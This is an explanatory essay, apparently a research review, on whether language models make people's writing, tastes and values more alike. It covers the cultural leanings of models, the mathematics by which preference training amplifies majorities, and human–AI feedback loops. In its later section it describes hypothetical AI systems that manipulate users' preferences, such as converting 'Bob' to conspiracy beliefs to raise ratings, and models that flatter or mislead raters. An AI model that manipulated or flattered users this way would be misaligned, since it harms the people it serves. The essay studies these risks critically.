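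People in different cultures could enjoy the same films and still hold different values. Much of what people watch and hear is still local, and they may trust it more than imports as a guide to how to live, as Brazilians seem to have done with Globo's novelas. People can also enjoy a story without accepting its morals. Families in Lahore and Sydney might both love a film about a runaway bride, though one of them might take it as a warning.

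Shared media might also have drawn values together a little while something stronger pushed them apart. Suppose two countries start 20 points apart on the importance of obedience. Over ten years, films bring them 2 points closer, and changes in politics and religion push them 5 points further apart. They end up 23 points apart, when they would have been 25 apart without the films. The survey therefore shows that shared entertainment isn't strong enough to make everyone's values converge, though it may still have some influence.

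### A foreign influence in the user's own language

A Pakistani viewer can easily tell that an American film is American and discount what it implies about marriage. A language model writes in the user's own language and about the user's own life. If its writing reflects American assumptions about what a wedding speech or a letter to a father should be like, the user may not recognise them as foreign. People in almost every country also get help with such writing from the same few systems.

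Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* that language models differ in kind from earlier technologies. Schools, books and search engines also spread the same ideas to many people, but each person still had to understand the ideas, fit them into what they already knew and apply them later, and people did this differently. A language model can also do the reasoning and find the words, so people may no longer turn shared material into thoughts of their own.

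Sourati and colleagues add that the models pull people towards the groups most heavily represented in their training data, rather than towards a neutral average. The opinions and expressive writing that models produce tend to resemble those of Western, liberal, educated men with high incomes. Telling a model to write as someone else often produces a stereotype. For example, when a model was asked for a visually impaired person's views on immigration, its answer began with a remark about not being able to see the border.

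They accept that some standardisation is useful, since a common style makes it easier for people to work together and can protect those whose dialect would otherwise count against them. But they worry about its extent, because people use the same models for more and more of their writing and thinking.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), by Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha, provides experimental evidence for part of this argument. The researchers asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about their culture, on topics such as a favourite food or festival, with or without suggestions from a model. The model tended to suggest things like pizza and Christmas. With its help, Indians wrote more like Americans, both in what they mentioned and in how they described it. The suggestions also sped up Americans'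 writing more than Indians', presumably because they suited Americans better.

### Local languages and local models

One reply is that a model doesn't have a single culture. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (2025), Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang gave psychological questionnaires to OpenAI's GPT and to ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, in both English and Chinese. In Chinese, both models emphasized relationships more and independence less, and reasoned more holistically, giving more weight to context. GPT was also more likely in Chinese to recommend advertisements that appealed to people's ties with others. Asking a model to answer as a Chinese person could move its English answers in the same direction.

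This is good evidence against the idea that everyone gets the same American answers. But a model's answers can differ between languages and still make people's views more alike. Suppose Americans average 30 out of 100 on the importance of one's duties to others, and people in China average 70. If the model's answers average 40 in English and 60 in Chinese, they differ in the same direction as the two groups' views. But if both groups moved halfway towards the model's answers in their own language, they would average 35 and 65, and the gap would shrink from 40 points to 30.

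Chinese is also a favourable case because models have so much Chinese text to learn from. They have far less text in languages with few speakers, so in those languages they may rely more on patterns from English. And many people use AI in a second language. An Indian who writes to colleagues in English will not benefit from whatever the model does differently in Hindi or Tamil.

Countries could also build their own models. The history of music suggests that local producers can survive alongside large foreign ones, and that government support can help. But musicians in a small country can write songs with little money, while training a leading language model is very expensive. The phrases shared by DeepSeek and GPT-4o suggest that a model's nationality may also matter less than a singer's. A national model trained largely on the same material as the American ones could, like French rap, be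 a local version of an American form.

It seems more useful to judge a model by what it writes than by where its developer is based. A foreign model trained on Tamil novels, letters and newspapers might serve Tamil speakers better than an Indian model that mostly translates from English.

### Writing alike without thinking alike

The strongest reason to doubt that language models will make values converge is that people can write differently without their values changing. An Indian writer who accepts a model's bland sentence about her favourite festival will probably still celebrate it the same way.

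AI editing makes the style of texts more uniform and removes signs of who wrote them. Sourati and colleagues describe research on Reddit posts, news articles, academic abstracts and personal essays. After a model had polished a text, it was harder to predict its author's politics, personality, gender or age. For instance, people who are more open to new experiences tend to use more long words, and editing weakened that connection.

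The writers' personalities and politics had not changed, but they had become harder to infer from their texts. This can protect privacy by making it harder for an employer or a government to work out private facts from someone's writing. It can also hide useful information. People at risk of Alzheimer's disease often drop small words or repeat themselves, and a doctor might miss these early signs if software corrected them.

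It can also mislead researchers. Someone who compared Indian and American essays from 2020 and 2026 might conclude that the two cultures had converged, when writers in both countries had only started using similar editing software. To learn about values, researchers would have to ask people directly or observe how they behave, as the World Values Survey and the studies of births did.

AI that changes how people write may sometimes change their values too. Jakesch and colleagues' biased writing assistant changed people's opinions as well as their posts, but it supplied arguments for one side. Agarwal and colleagues' model supplied phrases and examples on subjects such as food, which give people no reason to change their views on questions such as divorce.

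AI-assisted writing might affect readers even if it doesn't affect the writers. People learn what others believe partly by reading what they write, and the young may adopt those beliefs, as in Bisin and Verdier's model. If a Pakistani teenager reads thousands of posts by other Pakistanis that AI has moved towards Western habits, she may misjudge what people around her think and adjust her own views to match. For this to happen, AI would have to change the opinions in a text, not just its style. That is more likely when people ask AI what to say than when they ask it to polish a finished text.

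Nobody has yet measured such an effect across countries. The survey data end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers could use later rounds to compare people who use language models heavily with those who don't, but these groups would differ in age, income and education. In a better test, researchers would give randomly chosen people in several countries free access to a model in their own language for a year, then compare their values with those of people who didn't get access. Half of those with access could use a model adapted to local writing. If the ordinary model made people in different countries more alike and the adapted one didn't, the cause would probably be the ordinary model's leanings, which developers could change.

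## How training on preferences favours the majority

A language model gets its leanings partly from the text it is first trained on and partly from later training, in which developers reward it for answers that people prefer. People often disagree about which answer is better, and with the standard method, a slim majority can determine almost everything the model writes.

### From choices to rewards

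Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text. They usually train it to imitate good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, before training it on preferences. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) divides preference training into three steps.

First, raters look at two answers to the same request and choose the better one. They do this for many thousands of pairs.

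Next, the developer trains a reward model to give every answer a score. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores of two answers, $r_A$ and $r_B$, into the probability that a rater will choose A:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

The developer adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. If a share $p$ of raters choose A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

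Finally, the developer trains the language model to write answers with high scores while staying close to the original model. This training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities, $\pi$, have moved from the original ones, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty heavier. Without the penalty, the model might learn to write strange answers that score well only because of flaws in the reward model.

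*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) used this solution to introduce a popular shortcut, usually known as DPO. The developer trains the language model directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward model, and in the ideal case gets the same result.

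### How 60 per cent becomes 98 per cent

Suppose a model is equally likely to write a poem in style A or style B, and 60 per cent of raters prefer A. The gap between the scores is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.405. If $\beta$ is 1, the trained model uses style A 60 per cent of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer it. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of 1.5 to 1 are raised to the tenth power, giving about 58 to 1, and the model uses style A 98 per cent of the time.

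| Raters who prefer A | Model's use of A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1.

The calculation assumes that the reward model fits the raters' choices perfectly and that training reaches the exact solution, but developers often stop training before that point. The effect of a given $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

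These results also depend on the original model's even split between the styles. If it had used style A only 10 per cent of the time, the trained model would use it 14 per cent of the time with $\beta$ at 1 and 86 per cent with $\beta$ at 0.1. Even a $\beta$ of 1 therefore reproduces the raters' preferences only if the original model favoured neither style. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They add that stopping training early can't fully solve the problem, because training still moves the model towards a biased result.

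Researchers disagree about the cause. Slocum and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues blame the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the cause is the pursuit of the highest average score, which the penalty only restrains. They differ mostly in emphasis. Without any penalty, a model scores best by always giving the top-scoring answer, even if only 51 per cent of raters prefer it. A weak penalty leaves most of the pressure to do this in place.

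Amplifying a majority is often useful. If 60 per cent of raters pick the correct answer to a sum, a model should give that answer every time. Some disagreement is also error. Raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of this may have been noise. But the formula amplifies a majority for a style of poem in the same way as a majority for the correct answer to a sum.

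### What happens to real models

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues ran an early test in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, then had it write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning after preference training than after supervised fine-tuning alone, but they were about as likely to contradict one another.

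Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity in a preliminary test of models that follow general instructions, perhaps because their measures suited short texts. They also tried a heavier KL penalty, which according to the formula should have kept the model closer to its more varied original. Diversity fell further instead, so the formula doesn't fully describe what training does.

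Later work suggests that preference training is often not the main cause. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers release a copy after every stage of training. The researchers generated 16 answers to each request in 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table shows how much of the original model's diversity remained. In the last stage, the developers reward answers that software can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

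| Version | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero, which skips the first two stages | – | – | 93% |

Preference training removed 23 per cent of the original diversity from Instruct but only 4 per cent from Think. Think had little diversity left by then, because it had already lost 62 per cent by learning to imitate answers from just two other AI models. If many companies train on answers from the same few models, that may also help explain why their models give similar answers. The comparison is imperfect because the developers built Instruct from a partly trained Think.

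Differences in length can distort these distances. But preference training had its largest effect on Instruct in summaries and code reasoning, and the summaries were limited in length.

Some of the original model's diversity came from wrong answers, so losing that part was an improvement. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the comparison with correct answers only, 38 per cent of the fall in diversity remained on a set of programming problems, and 83 per cent remained on a test of following precise instructions.

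For stories, there is no correct answer. The original model's 16 stories amounted to an effective 6.9 different stories, compared with about 2.6 for the final Think and Instruct models. Yet an AI judge preferred the final models' stories to the original's more than 97 per cent of the time. Think's wording became more varied while its stories became more alike in meaning, much as Moon and colleagues found in college applications.

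On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics, Think lost 78 per cent of its diversity. Its answers still contradicted one another, which may mean that it expressed several points of view or just that it was inconsistent. Instruct's answers contradicted one another less, so it probably took a narrower range of positions. This fits a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, described in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), in which models trained with the usual penalty expressed a limited range of political views. It also fits work by Santurkar and colleagues, cited by Xiao and colleagues, which found that models often put over 99 per cent of their probability on the most common opinion.

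The problem extends to questions on which nobody has an opinion. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models on requests for which every option should have been equally likely, and the models gave the same option more than 94 per cent of the time.

### A liking for familiar text

Raters may make a model more predictable even when they think two answers are equally good. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people favour text familiar to them and easy to process, partly because of the mere exposure effect.

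To test this, they used a dataset in which raters had scored answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers to the same request. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness score to the answer that was more probable under a language model without preference training. The result held with two such models.

Suppose the score is an answer's true quality, $q$, plus a bonus for being typical, $\alpha \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. The solution then becomes

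$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

If two jokes are equally good, the second factor is the same for both, so only their original probabilities matter. Suppose these were 60 and 40 per cent. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent is 6, and the more typical joke's probability rises to 92 per cent, even if no majority finds it funnier.

The evidence for the bonus for familiar text is good, but its cause is less certain. "Familiar" here means probable to a language model, which isn't quite the same as something the rater has often seen. Two equally correct answers can still differ in how clear or complete they are, and clear writing may also be more probable, so raters could be rewarding good prose as well as familiar prose. In either case, training on their choices would favour typical answers.

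### Raters who want different things

A reward model usually sees which answer won but not who chose it or why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information hidden context. In the paper's hypothetical example, a chatbot advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and don't want to read about Pell Grants, which help students from poorer families. The developer trains the chatbot on everyone's choices, so it learns to leave the grants out.

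Suppose 80 per cent of users have high incomes, and each loses 1 point of benefit from reading about the grants. The other 20 per cent gain 20 points each. Mentioning the grants raises the average benefit by 3.2 points, but answers that mention them lose 80 per cent of the comparisons. If the model mentioned them in half its answers before training, training with $\beta$ at 0.1 would reduce that to about one answer in a million.

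A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always work out from such comparisons alone which answer has the greater average benefit. Ignoring the strength of preferences is sometimes good, because it prevents a few people with extreme preferences from outweighing everyone else.

With more than two possible answers, the majority's favourite doesn't always win. If raters compare every pair equally often, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an answer wins. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time. B beats A 40 per cent of the time and C every time, an average of 70 per cent, so B gets the highest score although most raters rank A first. If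 the model starts out equally likely to give each answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained model would give B about 95 per cent of the time.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this departure from majority rule as a known flaw of the Borda count. A model that gives everyone B is as uniform as one that always sides with the majority, though some people might welcome B as a compromise that nobody ranks last.

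### Who chooses the better answer now

The people who rate answers may not share the tastes of readers or experts. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers, nearly all from creative writing programmes, and several language models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors. Judges then compared the passages without knowing who had written them. When the models had only a prompt, the expert judges preferred the human passages 82.7 per cent of the time. After the researchers trained the models on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages 62 per cent of the time.

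The 131 judges without such training preferred AI writing in both cases. They tended to praise text that was easy to follow, while the experts paid more attention to voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives. A developer who relied on ordinary raters would therefore reward different prose from one who hired novelists. However, novelists trained on similar programmes might also agree too much.

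Raters respond to things besides quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists longer answers, certain formatting, flattery and a strong opening. Users who vote on answers respond to similar things. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website that collects people's preferences between models' answers in French, and warns that a model may win votes for its style or speed.

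AI models now make some of these choices themselves. For example, OpenAI's GPT models judged some of the pairs in the preference data for Olmo 3's Instruct version. An AI judge is cheaper than a person and can compare far more answers. But if developers all use the same few judges, those judges' leanings replace the disagreements among thousands of raters.

A common worry is that AI judges favour text written by AI. The formula for typical text suggests that a judge that scores probable text more highly would do so, because language models tend to assign higher probability to AI-written answers than to human ones. This bias would make the AI judge's 97 per cent preference for the final Olmo 3 stories less impressive. But the untrained judges in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment liked AI writing too, so replacing an AI judge with people won't necessarily remove the preference. Those people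 may also have already read a lot of AI text.

Models poorly reproduce people's tastes in music. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) had models from three companies answer survey questions as if they were particular people. OpenAI's model overestimated the share of people who like folk music by 64 percentage points. DeepSeek's and Anthropic's models overestimated the share who like gospel by 62 and 49 points, respectively. Much of what distinguishes listeners is the music they can't stand, so using models that report liking nearly everything as raters would hide differences that a developer might want to preserve.

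### Changing the formula or the prompt

Developers could change the training objective. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty in two, so that one number, $\beta$, controls how closely the trained model follows the original and another, $\alpha$, controls how varied its answers are. In the example with two styles, the model uses style A 60 per cent of the time when $\alpha$ is 1, whatever the value of $\beta$.

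The experiment used a model with seven billion parameters. After ordinary preference training, the model kept using the name Amelia in its stories about a doctor. The new method made the stories more varied and damaged the writing less than raising the temperature did. But making the answers fully proportional lowered their quality, and the best results came from a setting between full proportionality and the standard method.

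Xiao and colleagues tested a similar change on two small models. The gap between the models' answers and the preferences implied by the reward model shrank by 29 per cent in one and 41 per cent in the other. Because the answers were compared with the reward model, this doesn't show that they matched what people wanted.

Users can also get more varied answers by changing what they ask for. In verbalized sampling, a user asks for, say, five jokes with the probability of each, instead of one joke. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that this raised diversity in creative writing to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level, and recovered about two thirds of the original model's diversity. When people rated pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), the average was 1.83 for ordinary requests and 3.01 for verbalized sampling.

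Most of that improvement came from asking for several jokes, which scored 2.93 without mentioning probabilities. For stories, though, mentioning probabilities raised the score from 2.76 to 3.06. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did no better overall than a plain request for many answers.

The results for verbalized sampling suggest that developers can restore some lost diversity just by changing how they use a trained model, although Karouzos and colleagues conclude that they can't. Karouzos and colleagues tried turning off the Think model's reasoning, which didn't help, but they didn't ask it for several different answers at once. The language a model reasons in may also matter. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that having models think in a variety of languages broadened the cultural knowledge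 and values in their answers.

Most people ask a chatbot for one answer and accept it. A company could help by generating five answers and showing each user one at random.

### Pluralistic alignment

Variety among jokes is easy to defend, but it is less obvious how a model should handle disagreements about politics or morals. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways a model could respect these disagreements. It could present the whole range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective when a user asks for it, or give different answers in the same proportions as a population would.

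Slocum and colleagues give an example in which 55 per cent of people think the best way to reduce income inequality is to raise the minimum wage, 20 per cent favour education and training, 15 per cent a universal basic income and 10 per cent lower taxes on the wealthy. If a model starts out equally likely to recommend each policy and $\beta$ is 0.1, standard training would lead it to recommend the minimum wage more than 99.99 per cent of the time. A model that presented the full range of views would explain all four policies, while one that matched the population would recommend lower taxes on the wealthy to one user in ten.

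Explaining all four views seems best for this question, since most people probably wouldn't want a chatbot to choose a political position for them at random. A poem can't be in every style at once, so proportional variety makes more sense there. Slocum and Xiao and their colleagues have tested proportional answers, but only in small models.

Gathering preferences from more countries would make the data represent more people. PRISM includes people from 75 countries, and compar:IA adds French speakers. But if developers pool all the choices in one reward model, the added groups may still have little influence. Suppose 90 per cent of the data comes from a group in which 60 per cent prefer style A, and the rest from a group in which only 20 per cent do. Overall, 56 per cent prefer A. With $\beta$ at 0.1, both groups would get style A 92 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent if the second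 group's choices were left out.

Separate reward models would give the second group style B almost every time. That would preserve the difference between the groups but remove nearly all the variety within each. The 20 per cent of the second group who prefer A would be no better off than a minority under a single global model.

### A model for each user

Personalization could avoid this by fitting the model to each person, but existing methods often still favour what most people like. *Group Preference Collapse in Personalized Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that were supposed to learn individual users' preferences, and measured how often they collapsed, meaning that they gave the population's favourite instead of the user's own. In one test, where the questions specified sunny, rainy or cloudy weather, the collapse rate was 37 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning, 23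 to 46 per cent for other existing methods, and 15 per cent for a new method designed to prevent the problem.

Software can fail to find out what a new user wants. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a system trained, through rewards for good results, to ask users about their preferences. It asked eight simulated users, including a violin maker, a doctor and a student, the same three questions in the same order.

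Even successful personalization aims at people's preferences, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues are the wrong target. People work out what they prefer from their reasons and values, so a preference can change with the situation while the value behind it stays the same. Someone who picks one of two answers about euthanasia may agree with it, or may just find it better written.

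Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose many AI systems, each following standards that the people it affects have agreed on for its role. A writing assistant might have a duty to preserve the author's voice, whatever most raters think of it. The proposal is philosophical and includes no experiments to show how well it would work. A majority could also dominate the process of agreeing on the standards.

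## What happens when models learn from preferences they helped to shape

In preference training, developers treat people's choices as a fixed target. But reading, listening and writing with AI every day may change what people like, and developers may then train the next model on their new choices. Small effects could build up over many rounds.

### Rewarding a system for changing its users

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) argues that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for changing them. In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes them, so the first scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, so each later one scores +100. Over three steps the total is 100, more than the system can get by leaving him alone. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings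 Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. According to the paper, recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

The same incentive could narrow tastes. Suppose a music service has a lot of pop and little free jazz, so pop fans rate its suggestions at 8 out of 10 and jazz fans at 6. Turning a jazz fan into a pop fan takes five weeks, during which she rates the suggestions at 4. After ten weeks, her weekly ratings add up to 60 whether or not the service converts her, and over any longer period converting her gives a higher total. The same applies to every other jazz fan, so the audience's tastes become more alike. If listeners were easiest to please when their existing tastes grew stronger, the incentive would push their tastes apart instead.

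A system that plans less far ahead would protect the jazz fan, but shorter planning can encourage other kinds of influence, such as clickbait. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust the service less later, so only a system that plans further ahead has an incentive to avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximise when preferences can change. Each one has a serious flaw.

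| What the system should satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | It pays to convert Bob |
| The preferences they end up with | Any influence is acceptable if they approve of it afterwards |
| The preferences they started with | They can't change their mind |
| The preferences they would have had without the system | The system can't help them develop better ones, and may still influence them badly |
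| Their current preferences, without altering how these develop | The system may have to do nothing |
| Their preferences at the next step only | Clickbait |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set of preferences they could come to have, none of which may be worse off | The system may have to do nothing |

Training a chatbot on human ratings is close to the second definition, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters or misleads them can therefore get a high rating.

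Using a person's original preferences can also go badly, even though it sounds safest. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man, also called Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. If his assistant persuades him to become one, he will hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into it anyway, then keep encouraging him however unhappy he is.

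The mathematics provides no way to tell good influence from bad. A piano teacher who gets a reluctant child through the first dull months might produce the same ratings as the system that converted Bob. Carroll and colleagues also use simple examples, which prove that these failures are possible but not that they are common. A real system would convert Bob only if it learned during training that doing so leads to higher ratings.

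Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that developers govern how AI changes preferences instead of only satisfying them. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and values. A click mostly reveals a short-term want, so a model trained on clicks may learn little about the others. Kanwal and Tran also review research on how making a choice changes what people like afterwards, which happens most often when their original preference was weak or uncertain. AI might therefore change someone's taste in an unfamiliar kind of music more easily than a firm moral conviction.

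### A small bias passed through a model

Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested part of this loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). They showed people groups of faces and asked whether the faces looked more happy or more sad overall. People chose "sad" 53 per cent of the time. A model trained on their answers chose it 65 per cent of the time. New participants chose "sad" 50 per cent of the time before interacting with the model and 61 per cent afterwards.

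A model can exaggerate a bias like this just by trying to predict people's answers. If it could learn nothing from the faces, it would do best by answering "sad" every time, which would match people's answers 53 per cent of the time. The less a model can learn from the faces, the more it gains by relying on the most common answer. Preference training can similarly turn a slim majority among raters into nearly all of a model's output.

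Glickman and Sharot's chain ran from people to a model to new people. They didn't train a second model on the new people's answers, so their study can't show whether the bias would keep growing. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) also object that laboratory tasks such as sorting images into two categories are unlike the way people normally use AI.

### Counting the same opinion twice

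Qiu and colleagues propose that feedback between people and language models will eventually lead whole populations to settle on false beliefs. They use "lock-in" to mean that one belief becomes permanent while the alternatives disappear, so it includes narrowing.

In one mathematical model, an AI and $N-1$ people all try to estimate the same quantity, such as the cost of a policy. At each step, everyone gets some new but imperfect evidence. People share their beliefs with the AI, which combines them and reports the result to everybody. Each person then treats the report as independent evidence, even though it already includes their own earlier opinion. The AI likewise treats people's opinions as independent evidence, even though its own reports have influenced them.

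Let $\lambda_1$ be the model's trust in each person and $\lambda_2$ each person's trust in the model. Trust of 1 means taking the other's stated certainty at face value, and 0.1 means counting it for a tenth. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group settles on a false belief if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

If the model becomes too certain by one unit, each person who hears its report becomes too certain by $\lambda_2$ units and passes $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ units back to the model. With $N-1$ people, the model gets back $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ units. If that is more than one, the false certainty grows on every round trip, while new evidence adds only a steady amount.

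With one model and 100 people, trust slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough for false certainty to grow. If trust is 0.2 in each direction, false certainty quadruples on every round trip and is more than 1,000 times as large after five. New evidence then has almost no effect, so the group becomes increasingly certain of an estimate that depends on what it happened to observe early on.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because "false" here covers any estimate that is not exactly right. If the early evidence was good, the group could settle permanently on an estimate that is wrong by only a tenth of a per cent.

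The condition is also easy to meet only if trust in each opinion stays the same as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each opinion less when there are more opinions. If the model gave each of 100 people a hundredth of the weight, lock-in would occur only if people trusted the model more than their own evidence. Nobody has measured these trust levels for real chatbots.

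Lock-in could still happen if each person had a separate assistant. With one person and one assistant, the condition for lock-in is that their two trust levels multiply to more than 1. This is harder to meet than the condition with 100 people, but if it were met, each person could get stuck on a different belief, which would be lock-in without narrowing.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, given opinions from a Reddit debating forum. Each copy repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy that summarised what the group believed. Opinions converged on all four topics tested, and settled near one end of the scale instead of at a compromise. But the researchers told the copies how much to trust the authority, so the simulation can't show whether people would trust a chatbot that much.

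### A year of conversations with ChatGPT

To study real users, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted millions of concepts and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They measured diversity by how far apart two randomly picked concepts tended to be on the tree.

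Over the year, the diversity of these value-related concepts fell in people's messages to GPT-4 but rose in their messages to GPT-3.5. Some users may have moved certain kinds of tasks from one model to the other, though Qiu and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference.

They also checked whether the trend changed when OpenAI updated its models. On their main measure, it turned downward at all three updates with enough data. They then followed the most active 1 per cent of users, adjusting for factors such as language and how long each person had used the site. All six versions of this analysis pointed to less diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the version using the main measure was not one of them ($p = 0.07$).

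Even a clear fall in diversity after each update would not prove that a loop caused it. An updated model might be better at certain tasks, so people would bring it more of them. Or it might influence people without learning anything from them. The messages also show what people wanted to discuss, not necessarily what they believed. A student who asks for help with an essay on abortion adds the same concept whichever side she is on. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as early evidence and say they don't know why diversity fell. They suggest that AI companies could run randomised experiments on their own users.

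### Does a theorem about facts apply to tastes?

The theorem assumes that everyone is trying to estimate the same true value, so it doesn't cover questions with no single true answer, such as how enjoyable an opera is. Qiu and colleagues suggest that populations could also converge on harmful beliefs where there is no objective truth.

We can adapt the equations by giving each person their own true answer, such as how much they would enjoy opera. Suppose people still treat the model's report as evidence about themselves, and the model has no evidence except what people tell it. If $k$ stands for $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ and is below 1, a person whose true answer is $\mu_i$ settles on

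$$(1-k)\,\mu_i + k\,\bar{\mu}$$

where $\bar{\mu}$ is the average true answer. If half the population would enjoy opera at 30 out of 100 and the other half at 70, and $k$ is 0.5, they come to expect 40 and 60. The gap halves although nobody is locked in, since new experience could still change their minds. If $k$ is above 1, everyone ends up with the same expectation.

But people who have seen an opera know whether they enjoyed it, so they have little reason to take a chatbot's word for it. They are more likely to trust a chatbot about an opera they haven't seen. They may also defer to it on moral questions, where many people think there is a right answer but can't check it. The theorem is therefore probably a better guide to some values than to tastes.

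Tastes could also converge for a reason the theorem leaves out. If people come to like what they often hear, their true answers change too. Going to the opera would then reveal a taste that earlier recommendations had helped to form.

### Assistants that hold people to their past

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, models a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. The model has no fixed true answer, because the best values for a person to hold depend on a social environment that keeps changing. At each step, the user moves part of the way towards the values that suit the environment and part of the way towards the assistant's estimate of her values. The assistant then updates its estimate to match her more closely. The estimate is always somewhat out of date, so it pulls her back towards values she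 used to hold.

If the environment changes at a steady speed $v$, she eventually follows it at the same speed but stays behind by

$$\frac{a+l}{l\,w}\,v$$

where $a$ is the assistant's influence on her, $l$ is how fast the assistant learns and $w$ is how fast she learns from the environment. The assistant's picture trails her by $v/l$, so it pulls her back by $av/l$ at each step. To keep moving at speed $v$, she needs a forward pull of $v + av/l$. That forward pull is $w$ times her distance from the environment, which gives the formula.

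With $l$ at 0.1 and $w$ at 0.05, a user whose assistant has no influence ($a = 0$) stays 20 steps behind. Raising $a$ to 0.1 doubles the lag to 40 steps. With the same influence, an assistant that learned five times as fast would reduce the lag to 24 steps. Much of the added lag therefore comes from assistants being slow to learn that their users have changed.

Users may not notice the lag. In the model, people rely on an assistant when its picture of them is accurate, so a user can remain satisfied with the assistant even when both are out of date. Flattery makes this worse by hiding the gap between them.

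The lag can also slow society if institutions respond to what people value. Suppose outside forces push the environment forward, while people's existing values pull it back with a strength of 0.05. With the same settings as before, the environment changes at half the speed it would without that pull when assistants have no influence, and at a third of that speed when $a$ is 0.1.

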